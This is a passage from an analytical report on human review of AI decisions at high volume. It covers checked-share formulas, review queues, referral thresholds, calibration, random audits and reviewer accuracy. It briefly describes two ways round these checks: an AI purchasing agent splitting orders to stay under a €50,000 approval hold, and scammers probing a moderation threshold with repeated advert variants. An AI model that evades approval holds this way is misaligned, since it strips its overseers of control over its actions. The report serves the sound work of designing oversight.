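An organisation in that position can let the backlog grow, let some cases through unchecked, or limit what comes in. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of AI output that an organisation can check:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity / human load)

The share m is the part of the checking that a machine can do at any volume, for instance by running automated tests on code. People do as much of the rest as they have capacity for. The human load is the capacity they would need to do all of it. The checked share can't exceed 100%.

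In Gan's example, machines can do 20% of the checking and people can do half of the rest. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If AI doubles output and the number of reviewers stays the same, people can cover only a quarter of their load, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%. To get back to 60%, the organisation would have to double its human capacity or raise the share machines can check from 20% to about 47%.

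The formula leaves out the error rate of the unchecked output and the choice of which cases people should check. Checking 40% of the output could be fine if the other 60% is nearly always right. The formula also treats human capacity as fixed in the short run. Over a longer period the organisation can hire, but Gan suggests that people learn to judge work partly by doing it. If AI takes over the work that juniors used to learn from, there could be fewer capable reviewers years later. Gan has not tested that prediction.

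The formula also assumes that each check takes the same effort when volume rises, but reviewers under pressure may check less thoroughly. Gan found that papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, have still received about four reviews each since 2021, even though submissions have grown. But reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers have become less confident in their judgements, which a count of completed reviews would not show.

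Bartolucci and Vivo show that checking less can be a rational response to congestion. In their model, a reviewer skips any draft whose chance of containing an error is below

θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of keeping other cases waiting, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer skips more drafts and spends less time on the others. In one example, risky drafts become more common, which adds to the work and lengthens the queue. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer now passes drafts with a one-in-four chance of an error without checking them. This is a prediction about an ideal reviewer, not an observation of real ones, but it gives managers a reason to look at the checked share during busy hours separately from the daily average.

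The remaining option is to limit what enters the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a cap on the submissions that reach human reviewers directly, with a costlier route for any excess. If a team can do K hours of review a day and new cases need A hours, then

tomorrow's backlog = today's backlog + A − K

or zero if that is negative. A team with 80 hours a day and 88 hours of new work falls behind by eight hours daily, and after ten days a new case waits a full day. A cap prevents this and leaves reviewers time to do the work properly. It costs the people whose cases take the slower route, and a second queue forms there if that route has too little capacity of its own.

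An organisation can also limit how many cases its software refers to reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* describes a system that refers fewer uncertain cases when reviewers are at capacity by allowing a slightly higher error rate. This keeps the queue short but leads to more mistakes, which the organisation should count as part of the cost of having too few reviewers.

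### Ways round a short window

*Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* distinguishes three requirements for meaningful human control of a machine: understanding, time, and the ability to intervene. A high volume of fast decisions removes the time, and an irreversible action removes the ability to intervene. When there is too little time for a check, an organisation can sometimes change what happens in that time so that a later check still has some effect.

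**Provisional action.** After-the-fact review can still limit the harm if the machine takes only actions that people can easily undo. The main consequence of a slow review is then extra cost. For example, security software might disconnect a laptop from an office network within a second of detecting a possible virus, leaving an analyst to reconnect it if the alarm was false. Suppose this happens 40 times a day and 36 of the alarms are false. If each false alarm costs an employee half an hour of work at $45 an hour, the total is $810 a day on top of the analyst's wages. If the analyst reconnects each laptop in five minutes, the total falls to $135.

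A provisional action fails when nobody can undo it. Reconnecting a laptop takes a moment, but if the software cuts off a machine that controls a patient's drip, the harm may be permanent. Neglect can also make the action final, since the laptop stays disconnected all weekend if no analyst is on duty. Besanson defines an action's reversibility window as the time in which people can undo it without growing costs, and argues that a referral is too slow if the expected wait is longer.

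An automated system can run at full speed and wait for a person only before a step that can't be undone. In Besanson's example, an AI agent handles purchasing for a company. It can compare suppliers and draft orders by itself, but software holds any order of €50,000 or more for a manager, who has 600 seconds to approve, change or reject it.

A hold delays good orders along with bad ones, and someone has to be available to release them. Whether ten minutes is enough depends on how busy the reviewers are. If the orders went to the team of ten reviewers described above, only about one in 33,000 would wait more than ten minutes at 90% utilisation. At 99% utilisation, about 35% would wait that long, although the figure would be lower if expired orders left the queue. A hold also covers only the step the designers chose. An agent that places two orders of €30,000 with the same supplier avoids the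 €50,000 limit, unless the software adds them together.

Besanson suggests referring cases earlier when reviewers are too slow. This gives each reviewer more time, but it may also increase the number of cases referred. Besanson notes that a stricter referral rule lengthens the wait, especially when the team is already busy. Earlier referral is therefore useful mainly for a team with spare capacity.

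Every hold needs a rule for what happens if no reviewer answers. Besanson requires the software to deny the action. If the software went ahead, actions would go unchecked when reviewers were busiest. The veto at level 6 of the ten-level scale has this weakness.

Denial by default is harmful when most of the waiting cases are sound. If 5% of the held orders are bad and managers run out of time on a random selection, the default blocks 19 good orders for every bad one. A company that lets many orders expire has in effect automated their rejection, even if its policy requires human approval. Anyone who can trigger many referrals can also use the default to halt legitimate business.

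A default is safe only if waiting does little harm. An order for office chairs can wait a day without harm. If the order is for a hospital's last supply of a drug, denying it and approving it without a check are both dangerous, so the hospital has to pay for a reviewer to be available in time.

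## Choosing which cases a person sees

An organisation that can't check every decision has to choose which ones to review before it knows which are wrong. Most selective review relies on a score. Suppose software estimates the chance, p, that a social media post follows the platform's rules. It publishes the post if p is above an upper threshold, removes it if p is below a lower one, and sends everything in between to a person. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more posts to people, so the software has fewer chances to make a mistake.

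### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the best rule for referring cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In this literature, "reject" means that the machine declines to decide, whether the case is good or bad. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and a referral to a person costs c. If the software chooses the more likely answer, its expected cost is the chance that this answer is wrong, so it should refer the case when that chance exceeds c. With two possible answers, this means referring the case when p, the probability of one of them, is between c and 1 − c. In the example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the software decides alone when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

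Here c is the review cost divided by the loss from an error. If a check costs $0.15 and a mistake on a post costs $0.50, c is 0.3, so people see only the posts between 0.3 and 0.7. This range follows from the break-even rule with a perfect reviewer. With the 80% catch rate assumed earlier for posts, it narrows to 0.375–0.625. If c is 0.5 or more, no referral is worth its cost, because the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

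Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the referral rate changes with the threshold. Suppose an organisation raises the chance of error it tolerates from 10% to 11%, and 1,000 cases move from people to the software. The software will get about 105 of them wrong, because each has a 10% to 11% chance of error. A manager could forecast the error rate at any threshold this way without checking cases, but only if the scores are accurate probabilities.

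### Learning to defer

Chow's rule depends only on how uncertain the machine is, not on how likely the person is to be right. Suppose the software has 60% confidence in its decision on each of two posts. One is in a regional slang that the reviewer speaks and would judge correctly 95% of the time. The other is a blurred photo that the reviewer would judge correctly 55% of the time. Under Chow's rule, either both posts go to the reviewer or neither does, even though the reviewer would probably do worse than the software on the photo.

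Learning to defer is a method of training software to estimate both chances. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard rule, which sends a case to the person if

chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the machine's best answer is right

This version ignores the cost of the person's time. If each check has a cost c, a post goes to the reviewer only when the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the machine's by more than c. With c = 0.3, the slang post still goes to the reviewer, because the difference is 0.35. A post that the machine would get right 90% of the time and the reviewer 99% of the time stays with the machine, because the difference is only 0.09.

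The software learns a reviewer's strengths from past cases that have both the reviewer's answer and the correct one. These records are expensive to collect and go out of date when the reviewers change. A reviewer's accuracy can also vary with fatigue, so Mou and colleagues let the rule for choosing cases change over a session. In tests on everyday images, with simulated reviewers based on three real annotators, this raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points.

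### Spending a fixed review budget

A cost threshold may select more cases than the staff can handle. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start from the number of cases people can review and look for the best pair of thresholds within it. If the goal is overall accuracy and the reviewer is always right, the gain from reviewing a case is

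gain = the smaller of p and 1 − p

Reviewing a case at p = 0.5 adds 0.5 correct decisions on average, while reviewing one at 0.9 adds 0.1. The organisation should therefore start with the cases nearest 0.5 and work outwards until the budget runs out.

Other goals move the centre of the range. Suppose publishing a harmful post is nine times as bad as removing an acceptable one. The software should publish only if p is above 0.9, and the posts most worth reviewing are those near 0.9. Muric and Minton discuss F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of accepted cases that are truly positive) with recall (the share of truly positive cases that the system accepts). The cutoff that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 the system can reach. If the best F1 is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.4, and the range worth reviewing may be wider on one side of the cutoff than the other.

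*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on whether the reviewer can fix the problem, as well as on the factors in the break-even rule. A reviewer can't do much with a doubtful answer if the evidence needed to settle it is missing.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases with scores clustered near 0 and 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. With 20% of cases under review, the best F1 was about 0.93, and each further case reviewed raised it by less. They then applied the method to their company's software for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. F1 was above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of record pairs under review. However, they had no correct answers to check these pairs against, so they calculated F1 from the scores, assuming that the scores were accurate and the reviewers made no mistakes. If the software is overconfident, the true F1 is lower.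 The main objective in their paper counts only correct positives, so a system could maximise it by accepting everything. The rule about cases near 0.5 holds when the objective is the total number of correct decisions, an alternative they mention in a footnote.

Lonkar picks the threshold with the lowest total cost among those that meet both the budget and the hard limits on error described earlier. When none does, Lonkar holds that the system doesn't qualify to act alone, and that nobody may relax the limits after seeing the test results. A stricter threshold always sends more cases to people, but it lowers the error rate among the rest only if the cases it removes are more error-prone than average.

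### What good selection saves

Suppose software decides a million cases and gets 10,000 (1%) of them wrong. People can review 5% of the cases, at $0.15 a check, and they correct 80% of the errors they see. If the 5% the software is least certain about contain 60% of the errors, reviewers see 6,000 errors and correct 4,800. If the 5% were chosen at random, they would see only about 500 errors and correct about 400.

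| Cases reviewed | Checks | Cost | Errors corrected | Cost per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain 5% | 50,000 | $7,500 | 4,800 | $1.56 |
| Random 5% | 50,000 | $7,500 | 400 | $18.75 |
| All | 1,000,000 | $150,000 | 8,000 | $18.75 |

Reviewing every case instead of only the least certain 5% costs another $142,500 and corrects 3,200 more errors, at about $44.50 each. The organisation should therefore review only the least certain 5% if an error costs $10, but every case if an error costs $100.

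The twelvefold advantage over random review depends on the assumption that 5% of cases hold 60% of the errors. Real scores can do much worse. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model identified which stage of treatment 136 patients had reached, and clinicians checked its answers. To bring the remaining error down to 5%, they had to review 112 patients in random order, or 84 if they started with those the model was least confident about. A selector designed for the task reduced this to 63, a useful reduction but still almost half the records.

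### Routing between two models and a person

Organisations can often send a difficult case to a more expensive model before they involve a person. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, in *The Differential Reasoning Router*. The software had to decide whether a picture met the 11 rules for a product's main image. Some rules were objective, such as a ban on added text, and others called for judgement, such as whether the product was the main focus. The cheaper option was a language model that answered directly, and the more expensive one was the same model with time to reason.

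The router estimates each option's chance of being right. It sends the image to a person if both chances are low or both models seem likely to fail. Otherwise it pays for reasoning only if the expected gain in accuracy justifies the extra computing cost. On 1,405 test images it produced three zones:

| Zone | Who decides | Share of images | Cheap model right | Reasoning model right | Both wrong |
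|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Cheap model | 40.6% | 76.7% | 78.6% | 12.8% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning model | 37.7% | 75.1% | 79.6% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguity | Person | 21.7% | 39.7% | 33.8% | 50.8% |

Choosing between the two models without any human review gave 69.5% accuracy. Sending the ambiguous 21.7% of images to people raised it to 82.8%. Lyu and colleagues counted every human decision as correct, so part of this gain follows from that assumption. Perfect reviewers given a random 21.7% of the images would have raised accuracy to only about 76%, and the rest of the gain came from choosing which images to send. If the reviewers had been right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would have been about 78.5%. People may well disagree with each other on these images, because whenever both models failed the same rule, it was one that calls for judgement.

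A simpler router, which sent images to people when both models reported low confidence, reached 82.0% with 20% of images under review, so the more elaborate design did little to improve the choice of cases for people. It had a clearer advantage in computation, using 66% less than reasoning on every image would, compared with 55% less for the simpler router. Both routers left many errors uncorrected. About 22% of the images that the elaborate router did not send to people still got a wrong decision.

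### How selection fails

In the example of a million cases, 4,000 errors are outside the reviewed 5% because the software was confident about them. Confident errors can be a large share of the total. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested hate-speech classifiers trained on labels written by language models. Depending on the classifier, between 11% and 39% of the errors had confidence above 90%, so a person would have seen none of those if only cases below 90% were sent for review.

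Choosing cases by the model's stated uncertainty can catch fewer confident errors than choosing at random. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studied language models answering financial questions, where people could review 20% of the answers. Selection based on the models' outputs caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, while a random 20% would catch about 20%. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 26% to 40%. They still missed most of the confident errors, and an organisation can use them only if it has access to the model's internal activity.

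**Miscalibrated scores.** A score is calibrated if cases scored at 90% are right 90% of the time. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked eight models how confident they were in their answers to questions about images. On average, each model was overconfident by between 10 and 60 percentage points. Overconfidence affects a fixed threshold more than a fixed budget. If every score is too high but the order is right, the least certain 5% are still the right cases to review, but a threshold at 90% will select too few. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

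Scores also have to be calibrated for the decision the organisation makes. Lonkar warns that a reliable score for each piece of a document doesn't give a reliable score for the whole. If software reads each of 20 fields on an invoice with 99% accuracy, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole invoice right only 82% of the time.

**Changing inputs.** New cases may differ from the training data because a sensor breaks, the mix of cases changes or someone tries to mislead the system. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where a case falls between two answers, from novelty, where it is unlike anything in the training data. A model can be very confident about a novel case. A separate filter can compare each case with the training data and send unfamiliar ones to a person, regardless of the model's confidence.

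A model's confidence can become useless for choosing which cases a person sees when the inputs change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested image models for mapping the Earth's surface on increasingly altered inputs. As the alterations increased, withholding the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence helped less. For the most overconfident models, the remaining cases became less accurate than the full set, so withholding cases at random would have been better. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found a similar decline when cancer detection models were tested on images from a different hospital system.

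A filter for unfamiliar inputs doesn't help when the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed. This happens when a platform revises its rules, or when an innocent phrase becomes a code for selling drugs. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), recovering from a modest change of this kind took new labels and roughly halved the share of cases the software could decide alone. After a larger change, the software had to refer every case to a person.

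**Adversaries.** A scammer can submit many versions of an advert and see which ones appear immediately. Each attempt reveals a little about the threshold, and the scammer can reuse whatever passed. These adverts have excellent scores because the scammer selected them to pass. New kinds of attack can also score well without any probing. *PairAudit* (2026) examined software for detecting network attacks, with enough reviewers to check 10% of cases. The method first uses 5% to 7% of the review budget for an audit, then decides whether to change which cases reviewers see. In one test with an unfamiliar type of attack, reviewers corrected about 1,890 errors this way, compared with about 1,100 when they followed the software's original ranking.

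### Auditing the cases nobody reviews

Ordinary review can't reveal these failures, because reviewers see only the cases that the score selects. Suppose the confident errors in the example double from 4,000 to 8,000. Reviewers still see the same 5% of cases and report the same errors. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes how such failures can persist. If a few lucky results make the software look reliable at some level of confidence, it stops referring those cases and never gets the corrections that would show the mistake. The paper's algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of the software's accuracy until enough reviews have come back, so it keeps referring the kinds of cases it has little data on.

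A random audit avoids this circularity more simply, because every unreviewed case has a known chance of selection whatever its score. It also works against people trying to deceive the software. If reviewers check a random 1% of automatic approvals, a scammer with 1,000 approved adverts is almost certain to have at least one in the sample, while a scammer with 100 has a 37% chance of having none. Lonkar notes that automatic alerts about changing inputs can prompt an audit but can't measure the software's accuracy, which requires cases with known answers.

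The size of the sample depends on the precision the organisation wants. Choi and colleagues give the number of human labels as

n = θ(1 − θ) / τ²

Here θ is the error rate (or the accuracy, which gives the same result) and τ is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. The 950,000 unreviewed cases in the example have an error rate of about 0.42%. To measure it with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, people must check about 4,200 cases, which costs $630 at $0.15 each. Halving the standard error takes four times as many checks.

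An audit of 200 cases would be nearly useless here because it would find no errors 43% of the time, and finding none would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.5%. Small changes are hard to detect even with larger samples. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring with 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change in the right answers only 11.3% of the time.

When errors are rare, mistakes by the auditors matter too. Suppose they catch 80% of errors and wrongly mark 0.5% of correct decisions as errors. With a true error rate of 0.42%, they would report about 0.83%, and most of the decisions they marked as errors would be correct. A larger sample doesn't fix this. The organisation needs a second opinion on every reported error, or a separate estimate of the auditors' error rates to correct the result. Either makes an audit label more expensive than an ordinary check.

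Confidence scores can make an audit more efficient even if they are miscalibrated. The organisation divides the cases into bands by confidence, checks a random sample from each band and weights the results by band size. Choi and colleagues simulated this on exam answers from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that got 80.5% right. With 200 labels allocated in proportion to band size, the typical error in the accuracy estimate was 2.46 percentage points, slightly lower than the 2.8 calculated for a plain random sample. When every band got the same number of labels, the error was 4.56 points, because most of the labels went to bands with few answers.

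Another AI model can judge the answers instead, but people must first measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong ones. If it accepts 95% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones and 84% overall, the true accuracy is (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 80%. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a model with a judge, and only six needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit. A judge can agree with people on most answers and still be poor for estimating accuracy. For example, a judge that accepted everything would agree with people on about 80.5% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its verdicts would be the same whatever GPT-5.5's accuracy was. Running the judge also costs money. At $0.15 for a human label, only one of the 56 pairings would have been cheaper than asking people directly, and at $5 a label, five would.

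## How accurately people review at high volume

In the examples so far, each reviewer caught a fixed share of errors, usually 80%. In practice, the catch rate depends on how the work is set up. Reviewers may tire over a long session, they see few errors if the machine is good, and they usually see the machine's answer before forming their own. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory search tasks and from doctors reading scans, and some of it applies to review queues better than the rest.

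### Long sessions

People detect occasional targets less often the longer they spend on a task, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Mackworth had British air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after about half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break or even a telephone call could restore performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

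*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports an experiment in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. In one condition, 16 targets appeared in each 110-second block, and in the other only two. With frequent targets, people missed 29% in the first block and about 17% later. With rare targets, misses rose from 40% in the first block to 76% in the last. Each rare-target figure is imprecise because there were only two targets per block, but the gap between the conditions was clear from the fourth block onwards.

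Professional reviewers can stay accurate over long runs of cases. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from 1.07 million women. The share of cancers they detected didn't fall over as many as 200 cases read without a 20-minute break. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also got faster. In part of the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, so an easier second half can't explain the result.

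These experts worked at their own pace, and each image stayed on the screen until they decided. In a classic vigilance task, the signal disappears whether or not anyone saw it. The vigilance decrement is therefore a greater concern when people supervise a live process than when they work through a queue, although a strict hourly quota would reduce the queue's advantage.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

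Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change significantly. Professionals and novices didn't differ significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

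Telling people after every case whether they were right made the shift larger, presumably because they nearly always learned that there had been nothing to find. A review tool that repeatedly shows reviewers that the machine was right could therefore make them less likely to object. More generally, when a machine is more accurate, its reviewers have fewer errors to find and may catch a smaller share of them.

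### Trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion, even against contrary evidence. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham measured it in ten mammogram readers, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers judged cases unaided, then with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed they also looked at these cases slightly less. The test included only 14 such cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

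The AI tool did harm mostly when it failed to mark a cancer. When it marked healthy tissue as suspicious, readers cleared more of the healthy women than they had without it (39%, up from 21%).

Experienced reviewers are misled less often by wrong AI suggestions, but they still make many errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

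People who give good advice the right amount of weight will sometimes make a mistake by following it, but they will still be right more often than without it. A drop in their accuracy on the cases the machine gets wrong therefore doesn't prove that they trust it too much overall. The drop still matters, whatever its cause, when a reviewer's job is to catch the machine's errors.

### Which cases people should decide

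To find the best division of work, an organisation needs to know how people behave at each level of machine confidence. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reduce this to one curve, V(x). Suppose an AI estimates that a statement has probability x of being true, and its estimates are calibrated. V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so the person should decide only if

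V(x) > the larger of x and 1 − x

Economists call the curve V a sufficient statistic because a designer can use it without knowing why people respond as they do. The designer can combine V with how often the AI gives each estimate to predict the accuracy of any division of cases, including untried ones. This method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system came to show it.

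Agarwal and colleagues measured how people's accuracy varied with the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. GPT-4o made the estimates, and 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. When the AI's estimate was 0.57, people were right about 64% of the time, compared with 57% for the AI. When it was 0.81, they were right about 79% of the time, slightly below the AI's 81%. These results suggest that the person should decide when the estimate is between 0.33 and 0.69, and the AI should decide otherwise.

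A second experiment tested the predictions on new participants. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
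| AI if confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Splitting the cases between people and the AI did best, and showing people the estimate on their share of the cases made no reliable difference. Compared with the AI alone, the 16-second arrangement took about 19 minutes of human work for each extra correct answer. At $18 an hour, that is nearly $6, so the split is worth its cost only if a wrong answer costs more than that.

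Participants gave the AI too little weight, which looks like the opposite of automation bias. This was mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called certainly true, 16% were false. Yet they also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. People can work less because of an AI's answer and still fail to follow it when they should. The participants were amateurs, and Agarwal and colleagues note that earlier work with radiologists found distrust of the AI instead of overconfidence.

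They also used the curve to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. The AI alone gets 86.4% right. If people saw its estimates and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Accuracy would peak at 86.7% if people decided 13.9% of cases and the AI decided the rest. They did not test these predictions with new participants, and people might respond differently to an AI they know to be better.

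### What a lower catch rate costs

When a reviewer catches half as many mistakes, each check saves half as much but costs the same in wages. Suppose 3% of the loans a model approves are mistakes that cost $1,000 each, and an officer's check costs $15. If the officer catches 80% of the mistakes, a check saves an average of 0.03 × 0.80 × $1,000, or $24, for a net gain of $9 per loan. If the officer catches 40%, a check saves only $12, for a net loss of $3. Over 1,000 loans, the officer then corrects 12 mistakes instead of 24, and each correction costs $1,250, which is more than the $1,000 it saves.

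A better model can have the same effect. If its error rate falls to 2% and the officer still catches 80% of errors, the check saves $16 and just covers its cost. But if the officer catches only 60% because mistakes are rarer, the check saves only $12. A lender that assumed a constant catch rate would keep paying for a check that costs more than it saves.

### Remedies and their price

Seeded test errors are known mistakes that an organisation slips into the reviewer's queue so that errors seem more common. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), seeded cases with feedback raised the share of rare letters people found from 68.0% to 75.6% without adding false alarms. In another, people got no better at finding a type of target that never appeared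 among the seeded cases. Loan officers whose seeded errors are all inflated incomes may therefore get no better at spotting forged identities.

Becker and colleagues used one seeded case for every three real ones. For the lender, that would raise the cost of checking each real loan from $15 to $20. If the lender's catch rate also rose by 7.6 percentage points, the gain would be worth $2.28 per loan at the 3% error rate, so seeding at that rate would pay only if a mistake cost more than about $2,200. A few seeded cases are still useful for measuring the catch rate, even if they don't raise it.

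Double review costs twice as much, and the second reviewer has fewer errors left to find. If the first officer catches 60% of the mistakes on the original loans, a second who independently catches 60% of the rest saves another $7.20 for $15. The real saving is probably smaller, because people tend to miss the same things. Becker and colleagues report that one study found double review reduced the low-prevalence effect and another found it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared double review with single review plus seeded cases at the same workload. Seeding produced more hits but also more false alarms, with no convincing gain in people's ability to tell positive cases from negative ones.

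Asking reviewers to record their answer before they see the AI's gives them a view to defend. It also means they can't just confirm the AI's answer, so it saves little labour. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before seeing the AI's answer. Their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students. These figures compare people with their own earlier answers, so they don't show whether recording an answer first reduced the harm from the AI's errors.

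Studies have measured benefits from rotating staff in vigilance tasks like Mackworth's. If people can watch for only 20 minutes in every 30 and have no other useful work, each post needs 50% more staff. The case for rotation is weak when people work at their own pace. After a break, the mammogram experts went back to recalling more healthy women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting the experts choose how long their sessions last.

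Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those given sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given wrong advice in half the cases scored 73.3%. A warning on each case helped in a later randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Doctors who saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice. The rating came from three other language models, so every case needs three more model runs. The rating will also mislead doctors if those models share the first one's mistakes.

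An organisation can also give reviewers fewer but harder cases. In the earlier example of a million decisions, 1% were wrong overall, but 12% were wrong among those the software was least certain about, so reviewers who saw only the uncertain cases would see errors far more often. The effect is smaller when errors are very rare. Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that removing half the mammograms from a screening programme would raise the share with cancer only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Splitting the cases raised accuracy and saved time in the fact-checking experiment, but that experiment didn't isolate the effect of making errors more common. The drawbacks are that nobody corrects errors in the cases reviewers don't see, and each case they do see takes longer.

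### Whether weak review is better than none

A reviewer who catches few errors can still be worth keeping when each error is expensive. The check on the $400 machined part paid for itself at any catch rate above 6.25%. A named reviewer also gives customers and regulators someone to hold responsible. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that when AI models write and test software, people must keep both accountability and the authority to stop the system.

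Critics answer that weak review gives false assurance, which leads organisations to take more risk. Suppose the lender would use a cautious model with a 1% error rate if nobody checked its approvals, so 1,000 loans would include ten mistakes. Because officers check the approvals, it chooses a looser model with a 3% error rate and expects them to catch all but six of the 30 mistakes. If they catch only 40%, 18 mistakes get through, eight more than with the cautious model and no officers. Reviewers can also do harm directly by overturning correct decisions, as in the prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol.

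Responsibility is a weaker reason for human review when reviews are very short, as with some insurance claims, or when a software agent asks for permission at every step. A reviewer who has a few seconds per case can take the blame for an error they had no real chance to prevent. The lender could instead hold a manager responsible for the approval limits and the audit results, since the manager would have the power to change them.

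On the lender's figures, the critics are right if the catch rate is below 50% or if nobody has measured it. Testing officers only with planted errors can overstate the catch rate. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 means that the machine's errors are no harder to catch than the planted ones. If officers miss 30% of planted errors but 60% of the model's own, the ratio is 2, and a test using only planted errors would put the catch rate at 70% when it was really 40%. To find the model's own errors, the lender needs someone to recheck a random sample of the reviewed loans without seeing the model's or the officer's decision.

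## The cost of AI accuracy and the effect of scale

The examples so far assumed a fixed machine error rate, but an organisation can also pay for a more accurate machine, which leaves people less to do. Li and colleagues model a firm that chooses how much accuracy to buy. The first improvements are cheap and save a lot of labour, but each further improvement costs much more and saves little as the machine nears perfection. The firm may therefore do best to stop buying accuracy before that point and have people finish the work.

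### Labour saved and accuracy bought

Li and colleagues measure the work in a decision by its entropy, the amount of uncertainty someone has to remove to reach the answer. Suppose a clothing retailer's clerks sort returned clothes into eight equally common grades of wear. A yes-or-no question can halve the possibilities, so three questions are enough to reach one grade, and the entropy is three. If some grades are more common than others, the entropy is lower. The general formula, where p is the probability of each answer, is

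H = −Σ p log₂ p

Clerks make mistakes too. If they get about 6% of items wrong, roughly half a question of uncertainty is left in the finished work, and the firm requires no more than that of the AI. The share of human time the AI saves is

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

up to a maximum of 1. H_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI has done its part, and H_req is the amount the firm accepts. Suppose the AI narrows each item to two equally likely grades, which leaves one question. It then saves (3 − 1) / (3 − 0.5), or 80%, of the clerks' time on grading. The formula assumes that human time is proportional to the uncertainty a person removes. Li and colleagues cite experiments from the 1950s in which people's reaction times rose in a straight line with entropy.

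The firm's total cost is

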